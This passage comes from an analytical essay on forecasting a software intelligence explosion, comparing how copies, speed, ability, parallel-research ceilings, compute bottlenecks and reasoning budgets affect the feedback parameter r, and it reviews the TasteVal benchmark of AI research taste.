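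A developer has little reason to work only on ability, because it would miss algorithmic advances that make a model cheaper or faster to run without making it more capable. Greenblatt guesses that focusing entirely on ability would raise the gain from 1.2 to only 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations per OOM. The estimate mostly leaves out techniques that improve ability by using much more inference compute, so it doesn't show how long each copy should reason.

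The evidence for the 1.2 comes from several places:

- **Exams.** GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations of human test-takers on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on a calculus exam. Greenblatt puts the difference in effective compute between the two models at 1 to 1.5 OOMs, which suggests about one standard deviation per OOM.
- **Reasoning models.** On competitive programming and a mathematics contest, o1 beat o1-preview by about one standard deviation, and o3 beat o1 by about the same. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the earlier step was probably similar.
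- **Go.** AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, seems to have gained 2 to 4 standard deviations per OOM, but perhaps only about one without search during play.
- **Brain size.** People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. Extrapolating to a tenfold difference gives 6 standard deviations, or 3 if the training data have to grow along with the brain.

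Greenblatt bases the estimate mainly on the language models and raises it somewhat because of the brain comparison. Extrapolating from a 12% difference in brain size to a tenfold one is very speculative. As with the AI Futures Model's taste slope, progress on tests may also overstate progress in choosing research directions.

To estimate the mix's effect on research, the table converts copies, speed and ability into multipliers on research progress. It uses p = 0.3 for copies and Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.5 for speed. It assumes that 3.1 standard deviations of ability multiply progress by 3.7, as 3.1 standard deviations of research taste do in the AI Futures Model. These calculations are illustrative and are not Greenblatt's.

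| Gain from one OOM of effective compute | Effect on the pace of research | Equivalent number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many copies | 1.4 × | 3 × |
| 1.25 times the speed | 1.1 × | 1.5 × |
| 1.2 standard deviations of ability | 1.7 × | 5.4 × |
| All three | 2.6 × | about 24 × |

Ability contributes more than copies and speed combined, but the total is well below what Davidson and Houlden assume. With a capability factor of 2, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth 100 times as many copies and makes research 4 times as fast. If the increase is worth only 24 times as many copies, the capability factor is about 1.4.

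After a reader questioned the conversion, Davidson made a similar check by combining Greenblatt's estimate of ability with AI 2027's survey of researchers. This gave a speed-up of 2.2 times per OOM, while the model's median parameters imply 4 times. Davidson called the gap fairly big and said that the model might give too much weight to capability. Some of the gap arises because the 2.2 figure leaves out the extra copies and speed in Greenblatt's mix.

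The result also depends on which survey answer is used, because research taste is only part of a researcher's skill. The AI 2027 survey's figure for all skills together is 6.25. If 3.1 standard deviations multiplied progress by 6.25 instead of 3.7, one OOM would make research about 3.2 times as fast, and the implied capability factor would rise to about 1.7.

#### Rank order instead of standard deviations

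Greenblatt also considers measuring ability by rank, with each tenfold increase in effective compute improving an AI's rank among human professionals 20-fold, for example from the 2,000th best software engineer to the 100th best. Once the AI is the best, a further tenfold improvement in rank would be like becoming the best across ten Earths.

The two measures diverge at the top because each additional standard deviation improves rank by a larger factor. In a profession of 2 million people, moving from the median to one standard deviation above it improves a person's rank from 1 million to about 300,000, a factor of about 3. Moving from three standard deviations to four improves it from 2,700 to 63, a factor of about 43. A constant number of standard deviations per OOM therefore implies much faster progress beyond the human range than a constant factor of improvement in rank per OOM.

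Greenblatt's median forecast for the first year after full automation is 6 OOMs of effective compute. Under the first measure, an AI that starts near the top of its field gains 7.2 standard deviations. Under the rank measure, it improves its rank 64 million-fold, which would be only about 3 standard deviations if it started as the tenth best in a field of 2 million. On the same taste scale as before, the gain would make research about 21 times as fast under the first measure but only about 3.5 times as fast under the rank measure. With copies and speed included, the rank measure implies a capability factor of about 0.9, which is lower than if doubling training efficiency were worth just one doubling of copies.

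Greenblatt thinks standard deviations are the better measure overall, because the best Go programs are so far above people that no plausible number of Earths would produce a human who could beat them. But rank may be more accurate around the level of the top humans, where AI has tended to progress more slowly than standard deviations would predict. AI will be at roughly that level when it takes over the research, so if Greenblatt is right about both ranges, the capability factor could start low and rise later.

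### Which side of 1

The capability factor is one step in Davidson and Houlden's chain of adjustments to r, so changing it while keeping the others shows how much depends on it. Without the factor, the chain is

1.4 × 1.45 × 3/4 × 9/16 × 0.7 ≈ 0.6

The last number replaces their subtraction of 0.5 with a reduction in r of about 30%, whatever its previous value. As a result, r is about 0.6 times the capability factor, and it exceeds 1 only if that factor is above about 1.67.

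The table's last column shows the chance that r exceeds 1 if the uncertainty around the median stays as wide as in the published model, a factor of three in either direction. The results are illustrative recalculations, except for those in the row with a factor of 2.

| Basis for the capability factor | Factor | Median r | Chance that r exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capability factor | 1 | 0.6 | 27% |
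| Reasoning models on science questions | 1.2 | 0.7 | 33% |
| Greenblatt's mix, with the taste scale | 1.4 | 0.8 | 41% |
| Small machine-learning experiments | 1.7 | 1.0 | 51% |
| Davidson and Houlden's choice | 2 | 1.2 | 58% |
| Human productivity studies | 2.5 | 1.5 | 68% |

The exchange rate therefore determines whether the median is above or below 1. Even the evidence that Davidson and Houlden trust most puts r almost exactly at the threshold, and their central forecast of an acceleration depends on how much weight they give the human studies. Their one-year forecasts are less sensitive because they depend mostly on the initial jump.

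r can also depend on p, even though the historical starting estimate does not. Greenblatt's mix gives an r of about 0.8 when λ is 0.6. If λ is 0.4, as Davidson suggested in the online discussion, the same gain in ability is worth more copies, and r rises to about 1.1. If parallel researchers never duplicated each other's work, λ would be 1 and r would be about 0.6. The Hex result does not change with λ because it compares systems of equal strength.

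Greenblatt has published another estimate of what algorithmic progress is worth, in an *Appendix* that starts from costs instead of ability. It supposes that when algorithmic progress doubles training efficiency, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. Cheaper models are also smaller and somewhat faster, with speed rising as the cube root of the cost reduction. After a discount of 0.7 for parallel work, the exponents combine as follows:

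1.25 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3) = 1

A doubling of training efficiency thus doubles the output of research labour. Greenblatt raises the exponent from 1 to about 1.1 to account for investment in more productive models, and says that Davidson's older appendix implied a far larger boost. That appendix put r at roughly 1 to 1.6 for efficiency gains alone and at about 3 for efficiency and capability gains together.

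An exponent of 1 or 1.1 has to be converted before it can be compared with Davidson and Houlden's factor of 2, because the units differ. Greenblatt's measure of labour already includes the discount for parallel work, so doubling the copies raises it by a factor of only 2^0.7. Dividing the exponent by 0.7 gives a capability factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and an r of about 0.9. Greenblatt describes the inputs as not very principled and considers cost exponents from 0.5 to 2 plausible.

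### Difficulty exponents in different units

The difficulty exponent, β, causes a similar problem, because a doubling of software means different things in different models. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, research effort equals compute multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles effort. The AI Futures Project notes that GATE and Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model also convert research into gains in software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden's later model measures software in copies instead.

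If a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of copies, each doubling of copies corresponds to only half as much progress in training efficiency. Ideas then get only half as much harder to find over that doubling. The conversion is

β in units of copies = β in units of training efficiency / capability factor

Davidson and Houlden's β of 0.25 is therefore equivalent to 0.5 in units of training efficiency. The parallel exponent p also doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6, because one doubling of training efficiency adds two doublings of labour. The ratio of p to β is 1.2 in either unit.

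Taking the two exponents from different models is a mistake. The AI Futures Model's β is 0.315, measured against training efficiency. Dividing Davidson and Houlden's p of 0.3 by it gives an r of 0.95, which suggests that progress would slow down. Converting p to 0.6 first gives an r of 1.9, which suggests a strong acceleration. Neither value of r is a sound forecast, because the AI Futures Project chose its β to fit a model with different assumptions about experiments and taste.

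### Can average researchers replace a brilliant one?

The formula n = x^(1/p) gives a value of n however large x is. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper objected, much as Tadepalli does, that a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI systems might make advances in a month that no number of humans working in parallel could match. In that case, the historical rate at which human researchers produced ideas might be of little use for predicting what the new systems could find.

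*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents use extra compute, offers a way to see where copies stop being a substitute for a better researcher. It measures performance on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, provided that the agent can tell which of its attempts is best. This is because when one agent submits the best of ten attempts and an identical agent makes a single attempt, each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first agent wins ten times out of eleven, whatever the task.

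A researcher who leads an average colleague by 400 points beats that colleague as often as the best of ten average attempts would. An 800-point lead corresponds to the best of a hundred attempts. But if the better researcher's ideas are beyond anything the average one ever produces, no number of average attempts is enough. More runs of one AI model would have this limitation, since they keep drawing from the same range of ideas.

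Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average people could match a genius, but replies that converting ability into a number of researchers has to work only for small differences in ability. Suppose that raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation and tripling their number each make progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further standard deviation has the same effect, the model can represent a researcher who speeds up progress tenfold as about 500 copies, even though 500 real copies could not do the same.

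The reply depends on each additional standard deviation continuing to add the same proportion. Redwood Research points out in its estimate that the best scientists at AI companies seem far more productive than the median, so returns have not obviously diminished within the human range. Just beyond that range, they might still diminish sharply. They could also increase, because the first system to surpass every earlier researcher might find many ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for everyone before. Davidson thought comparing the best human researcher with the tenth best might reveal such an effect.

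A constant-elasticity formula, like the AI Futures Model's equation for coding labour and experiment compute, shows what happens if researchers' number and their quality are poor substitutes:

pace = [0.3 × N^ρ + 0.7 × q^ρ]^(1/ρ)

N is the number of researchers and q their quality, both relative to a starting value of 1. At the start, 1% more researchers make progress 0.3% faster, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. If ρ is close to zero, the formula behaves like theirs. If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other.

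*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a version for labour and compute in which ρ is −0.2 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress only about 30 times faster. The next table uses the same ρ to show how many copies would match a given gain from better researchers. There is no comparable estimate of ρ for quality and quantity, so the last column is only illustrative.

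| Gain in pace from better researchers | Copies needed, x^(1/p) | Copies needed if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × | 1.4 × | 1.4 × |
| 1.5 × | 3.9 × | 4.5 × |
| 2 × | 10 × | 17 × |
| 3.7 × | 78 × | 1,500 × |
| 5 × | 210 × | 260,000 × |
| 6 × | 390 × | no number is enough |

The two rules agree for a 10% gain, so it would be hard to distinguish them by studying small differences between researchers, but they differ by a factor of almost 20 for a 3.7-fold gain. With ρ at −0.2, extra copies alone can speed up progress by a factor of at most about 5.9. This limit is very sensitive to ρ, falling to about 2 at −0.5 and rising to over 1,000 at −0.05.

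A takeoff in which AI systems become both better and more numerous would not hit the ceiling, because raising q also raises the ceiling. If N and q both rise tenfold, the pace does too. Davidson's reply is therefore most convincing for a takeoff with large gains in ability, and less so for one driven by runtime efficiency alone, which adds actual copies of the same quality.

A company also trades actual copies for quality when it decides how long each one should reason. With the same compute, reasoning ten times as long means running a tenth as many researchers. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, that cut halves the pace of progress, however many researchers there were to begin with. With ρ at −0.2, a company that has already multiplied its workforce by a thousand would lose only 24% of the pace, and one that has multiplied it by a million would lose 7%. The second company would make faster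 progress overall if the longer reasoning improved q by more than about 8%. If quality and quantity are poor substitutes, a model with a constant p increasingly undervalues longer reasoning as the AI workforce grows.

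## Limits on copies, experiments and time

Nobody has tested whether the parallel exponent stays constant when a workforce reaches millions or billions. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked growth equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year. After full automation, the AI workforce could grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run up to 200 million AI researchers. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced worldwide over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

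If extra copies stop helping somewhere in this range, further progress depends on three things that longer reasoning affects: how good the researchers are, how many experiments they can run and how long each round of research takes.

### A ceiling on parallel research

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so many researchers can usefully work in parallel at any given time. A company can make twice as many goods by doubling everything in its factory, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

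Better tools can raise this ceiling. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once. Anthropic's "agent teams" coordinate the work of many AI agents on one project. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In the model, effective research input is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current tools can divide up and recombine.

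How quickly the ceiling rises then determines what happens after automation. The last column below gives an illustrative translation into the law of motion, assuming that the number of available copies doubles whenever software does, with p = 0.3 and β = 0.25.

| How fast the ceiling rises | What Trammell expects | Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | The usual result holds, and progress can explode | 100% or more |
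| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | An explosion still happens, but more slowly | Between 78% and 100% |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before automation, but does not keep accelerating | 78% |

With these exponents, even a ceiling that rises by half with every doubling of software would be too slow, and progress would fade.

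An explosion driven by copies therefore requires r to be above 1, but that is no longer sufficient. Historical data are little help in estimating the ceiling if, as Trammell thinks, tools have usually improved quickly enough that the shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling directly, by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to make a small language model train more efficiently. The results would show how large a group can get before additional agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much larger it can get with better coordination tools.

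AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal when AI takes over research, but only once. If the number of copies then grows quickly enough, it could still reach the ceiling. Assuming a constant p is therefore unsafe over a long takeoff, but nobody has estimated where the ceiling is, so it is unclear when the assumption fails.

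### When only reasoning can use the savings

Trammell treats better research taste as a separate way to speed up research, which a limit on useful copies does not block. The reasoning-budget equation shows how much then depends on it. Suppose that a company has reached a fixed ceiling on copies. It can no longer use a gain in runtime efficiency to run more researchers, so it gives each one a larger reasoning budget. If efficiency rises in proportion to software, as before, then

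growth rate of S = constant × S^(θ−β)

The parallel exponent has disappeared. The feedback parameter is now θ/β, and progress accelerates only if θ is larger than β.

If θ is 0.1 and β is 0.25, for example, r is 0.4 and each doubling of software takes about 11% longer than the last. Before the company reached the ceiling, the same θ hardly mattered, because extra copies, with p at 0.3, were a better use of the savings and kept r at 1.2. In a model that counts only copies, r would be zero beyond the ceiling and each doubling would take 19% longer than the last. If θ is 0.3, longer reasoning fully makes up for the lost copies and r stays at 1.2.

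Diminishing returns make that last case hard to sustain. With the formula Q = 1 + ln b, a company with p at 0.3 reaches the ceiling with a budget of about 10 times the baseline, where θ is 0.3. But θ falls below 0.25 at about 20 times the baseline, so the acceleration would end after roughly one more doubling of software, unless better models also gained more from each hour of reasoning.

Acceleration is easier to achieve if the ceiling on copies rises, even slowly. If it rises by about 41% with each doubling of software, the company can use half of each proportional gain for copies and the rest for reasoning. Copies alone would give an r of 0.6, but with the added reasoning, progress accelerates if θ is above 0.2.

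Some ways of reasoning longer could also run into the ceiling. If a company uses the larger budget to sample many answers and choose among them, the samples have to differ in useful ways. Trammell warns that copies of one model share biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared biases would also limit the benefit of having a hundred runs of one model vote on which experiment to try. Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can alter a neural network far more freely than a brain.

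### Can researchers replace experiments?

Davidson and Houlden assume that enough research labour can always make up for scarce experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests this assumption with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per employee. Labour and compute are good substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is zero, more labour is useless without more compute.

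The estimate of σ depends on what researchers need compute for. In the baseline version, research uses labour and raw computing power, and σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. In the other version, research uses labour and near-frontier experiments, which need more compute as the largest models grow, and σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

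Prices explain the gap. Although computing became much cheaper relative to wages, companies spent a smaller share of their budgets on staff, which suggests that they were replacing labour with compute. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies kept shifting their spending towards experiments anyway, they presumably could not do without them.

The two results lead to opposite forecasts. Whitfill and Wu derive a separate condition for an explosion in each case, assuming that AI fully replaces human researchers and hardware stays fixed. The table restates the conditions with λ for the parallel discount and β for difficulty. The last column illustrates them with Davidson and Houlden's central values: λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and a labour share of one half.

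| Labour and experiment compute | Condition for an explosion | r |
|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes (σ above 1) | λ exceeds β | rises towards 2.4 |
| In between (σ = 1) | λ times labour's share exceeds β | 1.2 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | ideas get easier to find, so β is negative | falls towards 0 |

The middle row is Davidson and Houlden's model. In the bottom row, progress could explode only if ideas got so much easier to find that a fixed human staff could cause the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible.

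These conditions describe the long run, and progress can accelerate for a while first if the inputs are only weak complements. The AI Futures Model's central ρ of −0.155 corresponds to a σ of about 0.87. If labour and compute start out equally important, with the same λ and β, progress accelerates until research labour has grown about ninefold. Davidson and Houlden expect cognitive labour to grow 900-fold as soon as AI takes over, so a company could pass this point on the first day. It would still benefit from the initial jump, but progress would slow from there.

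The evidence for either value of σ is weak. Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much compute the companies used for research, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate. Because the ratio is fixed, holding training compute constant also holds research compute constant, so the estimate depends entirely on whether companies employed fewer people when relative wages were higher. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites.

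Adding training compute to the regression lowers σ from 2.58 to about zero. This counts against the baseline, because σ should not change if the baseline describes research correctly. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. Experiments with little compute may not show what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

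### Quality as labour or as better experiments

Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as equally good. A modeller who adds quality has to decide where it belongs in the equation. If experiments are scarce, this choice matters more than the exact size of the gain in quality.

If a researcher who is twice as good counts as two researchers, quality is a form of labour, and a shortage of experiments limits its benefit just as it limits the benefit of extra copies. But a better researcher might instead learn twice as much from each experiment, which would ease the shortage. The AI Futures Model goes further and multiplies the combined output of labour and compute by research taste.

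The next table illustrates how much doubling quality would speed up research under each rule. The calculations use a σ of 0.87, treat labour and experiments as equally important at the start, and apply no discount for parallel work.

| Research labour relative to the start | Quality counts as labour | Quality improves each experiment | Quality multiplies everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 1.40 × | 1.40 × | 2 × |
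| 1,000 × | 1.19 × | 1.66 × | 2 × |
| 1,000,000 × | 1.07 × | 1.85 × | 2 × |

At the start, treating better researchers as extra labour has the same effect as treating them as extra experiments. With a million times as much labour, the same improvement in quality is worth 7% if treated as extra labour and 85% if treated as extra experiments. Davidson and Houlden convert quality into copies, which is harmless in their model because labour never runs into a ceiling. Adding an experiment bottleneck to that model while leaving quality in the labour term would also stop better judgement from helping.

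Different uses of reasoning probably belong in different parts of a takeoff model. An AI that thinks longer about how to write a program is supplying more labour, while one that thinks longer about which experiment would settle a question may get the same answer with less compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second version represents this saving with a term, x, which measures how much researchers gain by extrapolating from smaller experiments. If they can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000.

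They keep x fixed, assuming AI extrapolates no better than people do, and a fixed x does not affect whether progress explodes. Ordinary efficiency gains don't help either, because they let the company train a larger frontier model as well as run more experiments, and these effects cancel out. But if x rises as AI improves, progress can accelerate even when labour and experiments are perfect complements. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, each doubling of software would have to let researchers learn as much as before from an experiment about 25% smaller. That seems attainable for a while, although some methods work only at large scale, and no amount of thought would reveal this in a small test.

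### Dividing the chips

Reasoning has another drawback when experiments are scarce, because both use the same chips. A company that doubles the compute each AI researcher uses for reasoning can either run fewer researchers or take chips from experiments.

Let u be the share of chips that runs AI researchers, and let experiments use the rest. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research labour has an exponent of λ × α, or 0.3, and experiment compute has an exponent of λ × (1 − α), also 0.3. The pace of progress is therefore proportional to

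u^0.3 × (1 − u)^0.3

This is largest when u is one half. For any constant exponents, the best share for each use is its exponent divided by the sum of the two. If copies have reached their ceiling and the researchers' chips can only be used for longer reasoning, θ replaces the first 0.3. The best share for reasoning is then a quarter of the chips if θ is 0.1, and about 63% if θ is 0.5. Davidson and Houlden do not make this calculation, because they hold experiment compute constant.

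A moderate mistake in dividing the chips reduces the pace only a little. In the half-and-half case, using 25% of the chips for researchers instead of 50% still gives 92% of the best pace, and using 10% gives 74%.

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, σ, is not 1, the best split of chips between them changes as software improves. With equal weights, the best ratio of researchers' chips to experiment chips is E^(σ−1), where E is runtime efficiency relative to the start. At a σ of 0.87, a thousandfold gain in efficiency lowers the researchers' share from 50% to 28%, because each chip supports so much thinking that experiments become the scarcer input. At Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of 2.58, nearly all the chips would go to running researchers after the same gain.

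The AI Futures Project keeps its shares fixed, partly because its forecasters expected that a flexible split would change the results little. For the split between researchers and experiments, this expectation is consistent with the arithmetic. A fixed half-and-half division supplies at least half as much of each input as any other division could, so research input is never less than half of what the best division would give. In the example with a σ of 0.87, the loss after a thousandfold efficiency gain is about 10%. A company that gives its AI researchers a very small fixed share could lose much more.

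No company publishes the figures needed to check how it splits its research spending. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to report how much goes to people, data, experiments and inference for research, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. A takeoff model needs the share of inference compute that runs AI researchers rather than serving customers. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves the split between this and other uses to future work.

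Chips are improving faster at running agents than at arithmetic, which is why the agent capacity that Epoch AI tracks grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent capacity figure uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026).

If experiments depend mainly on arithmetic, they become relatively scarcer as the hardware improves. Suppose one company's capacity grew at these rates, with the split unchanged. At Davidson and Houlden's exponents, a year of hardware growth would make research 2.1 times as fast. If extra copies had stopped helping and θ were 0.1, it would make research only about 1.6 times as fast, and most of that gain would come from the experiments. (Both figures are illustrations that leave out the growing difficulty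 of finding ideas.)

Demand for reasoning can rise much faster than any of these capacities. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about once a month. At that rate, usage would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so growth will soon have to slow or draw on chips now used for something else.

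### The time cost of thinking

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for its researchers to finish thinking. In much research, a researcher runs an experiment and uses the result to decide what to try next. Trammell calls the part of an experiment that has to happen in order its serial depth. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one.

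Suppose an AI researcher deliberates for 100 minutes before each experiment instead of 10. If the experiment takes a day, each cycle of deliberation and experiment grows from 1,450 minutes to 1,540, and the researcher completes about 6% fewer cycles. If the experiment takes an hour, the cycle grows from 70 minutes to 160, and the researcher completes 56% fewer. The last column shows how much more progress each cycle would have to yield to make up for the delay.

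| Length of experiment | Research cycles lost | Improvement needed per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 82% | 5.5 × |
| 1 hour | 56% | 2.3 × |
| 1 day | 6% | 1.06 × |
| 1 week | 1% | 1.01 × |

If chips are plentiful and progress is proportional to the number of cycles, thinking for longer speeds up research until thinking takes up a fraction θ of each cycle. With θ at 0.3, research goes fastest when a researcher thinks for about 10 hours before a day-long experiment, or about 26 minutes before an hour-long one.

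This puts a second limit on the company that can use its efficiency gains only for reasoning. If it starts with 10 minutes of deliberation before each experiment, it could usefully lengthen that about 60-fold when experiments take a day, but less than threefold when they take an hour. Beyond that, more sequential reasoning would slow research down, even if the chips cost nothing. θ exceeding β would then no longer be enough to keep progress accelerating, unless the company could use more reasoning without delaying experiments.

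A company can deal with the delay from longer reasoning in at least three ways. A researcher with several independent projects can think about one while experiments for the others run. This keeps the chips busy, but it doesn't shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last. The company can also run many lines of reasoning at once and compare them, which takes little extra time but brings back the problem of shared biases. Or it can make the model think faster. If 100 minutes of reasoning ran ten times as fast, it would take the original 10 minutes. However, efficiency gains don't automatically increase speed, and Greenblatt estimates only a 1.25-fold increase in speed for each tenfold rise in effective compute.

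Even a week of deliberation would be a small delay for the largest training runs, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Deliberation slows research most when the work relies on many quick, small experiments, and better researchers might do more of this kind of work. If they learned to get the result of a day-long experiment in a tenth of the time, raising deliberation from 10 minutes to 100 would reduce the number of cycles they complete by 37% instead of 6%.

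## Measuring how much research quality longer reasoning buys

Modellers have so far had to guess θ, the percentage rise in the pace of progress from a 1% larger reasoning budget. To measure it, a researcher would give one trained model larger and larger budgets and record how much faster its research goes. Comparing each new model with the last instead measures how quickly research taste improves with training, which is the exponent m in the AI Futures Model. Recent models have improved so quickly that mistaking the gains between models for the gains from longer reasoning would put θ much too high.

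### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) collected both kinds of data in *TasteVal*. *TasteVal* tests how well a model designs experiments on a given problem and learns from the results. Early results prompted the AI Futures Project to change its taste parameters in 2026. The eight tasks include choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist adversarial prompts. In a published example that is not used in the test, the goal is to pick 500 million tokens of training text from five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small model trained on that selection predicts unseen text.

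To separate taste from coding skill, the study splits the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and never writes code for them. A fixed coding agent, Opus 4.8, implements each experiment on a single H100 graphics processor and reports the results. A run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Generating the Researcher's tokens doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

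Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, usually six times per task, and calculated a compute multiplier for each. The baseline is the best human attempt at each task. If the best expert needed 40 hours of processor time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

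Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, about a thirtieth as much as an expert's run. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled every 3 months (interval 1.7 to 5 months).

Progress looks much slower when measured by the quality of the final result. On that measure, the leading models' performance has doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change in that rate in December 2025. Opus 5.5's final improvement over a naive solution was only 1.14 times the best expert's. The two measures can differ this much because results improve slowly late in a run, so a slightly better result can require much more compute. For example, if the improvement grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.15, a 14% larger improvement would require about 2.4 times as much compute.

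Neither trend measures θ, because Jaffe and Sherburn ran almost every model at its highest reasoning setting. A newer model may have scored better because training improved its judgement, because it reasoned for longer, or for both reasons.

### One model at four reasoning budgets

They also ran a single model, Opus 5.0, at three effort settings and in a fourth arrangement called Super-Think. In Super-Think, after the Researcher submits an experiment, it must keep working until it has generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment has finished.

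| Opus 5.0 setting | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final result relative to the best experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 | 0.92 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 | 1.07 |
| Maximum | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Super-Think | 2.11 | 1.47–2.96 | 1.29 |

More reasoning helped at every step. In the Super-Think runs, the model often predicted an experiment's numerical result beforehand, listed conditions for stopping it early and searched the literature more widely. Because the extra thinking happens while an experiment is running, it should delay research less than the same amount between experiments.

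On the six tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn used to compare budgets, Super-Think was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as maximum effort, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18. (The table's ratio is 1.64, apparently because its rows do not all cover the same tasks.) The interval includes 1, so moving from maximum effort to Super-Think may have gained nothing. Taken at face value, the gain was equivalent to about six weeks of recent progress between models. With Super-Think, Opus 5.0 was statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.5, but at 42% greater total cost.

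A newer model mattered more than a larger budget. Even at low effort, Opus 5.0 had nearly five times the multiplier of Opus 4.5, which came out eight months earlier and scored 0.12 with a budget of 24,000 thinking tokens.

Effort settings can't be used to calculate θ, because labels like "low" and "max" don't specify amounts of compute. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) points out that developers implement these settings in different ways. Some models learn to respond to an effort keyword, the Qwen3 models have their reasoning cut off at a limit, and Kimi K3 is penalised during training for exceeding a token budget. Estimating θ therefore requires the number of tokens each model used.

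### From a compute multiplier to θ

Suppose that multiplying the tokens by b raises a model's compute multiplier from M₁ to M₂. The elasticity of the multiplier is then

slope = ln(M₂/M₁) / ln(b)

If ten times the tokens raises the multiplier from 1.0 to 1.5, the slope is 0.18. Converting this slope into θ requires assuming how the compute multiplier affects overall progress.

Better taste might only make experiments go further, as if the company had more compute for them. Experiment compute has an exponent of 0.3 in Davidson and Houlden's model, so θ would then be 0.3 × 0.18, or about 0.05. Alternatively, better taste might multiply all progress, as in the AI Futures Model, so θ would be the full 0.18. Likewise, Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 would make research about 1.3 times as fast as it would be with the best expert's taste in the first case, and 2.3 times as fast in the second.

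The definition of the multiplier is compatible with both numbers. Jaffe and Sherburn describe a doubling of taste as equivalent to a doubling of experiment compute, which supports the smaller number. But their runs perform one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the experiment time on the same hardware. If most of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, the whole project goes nearly twice as fast, which supports the larger number. The smaller number would fit better for a company that mostly runs many experiments in parallel.

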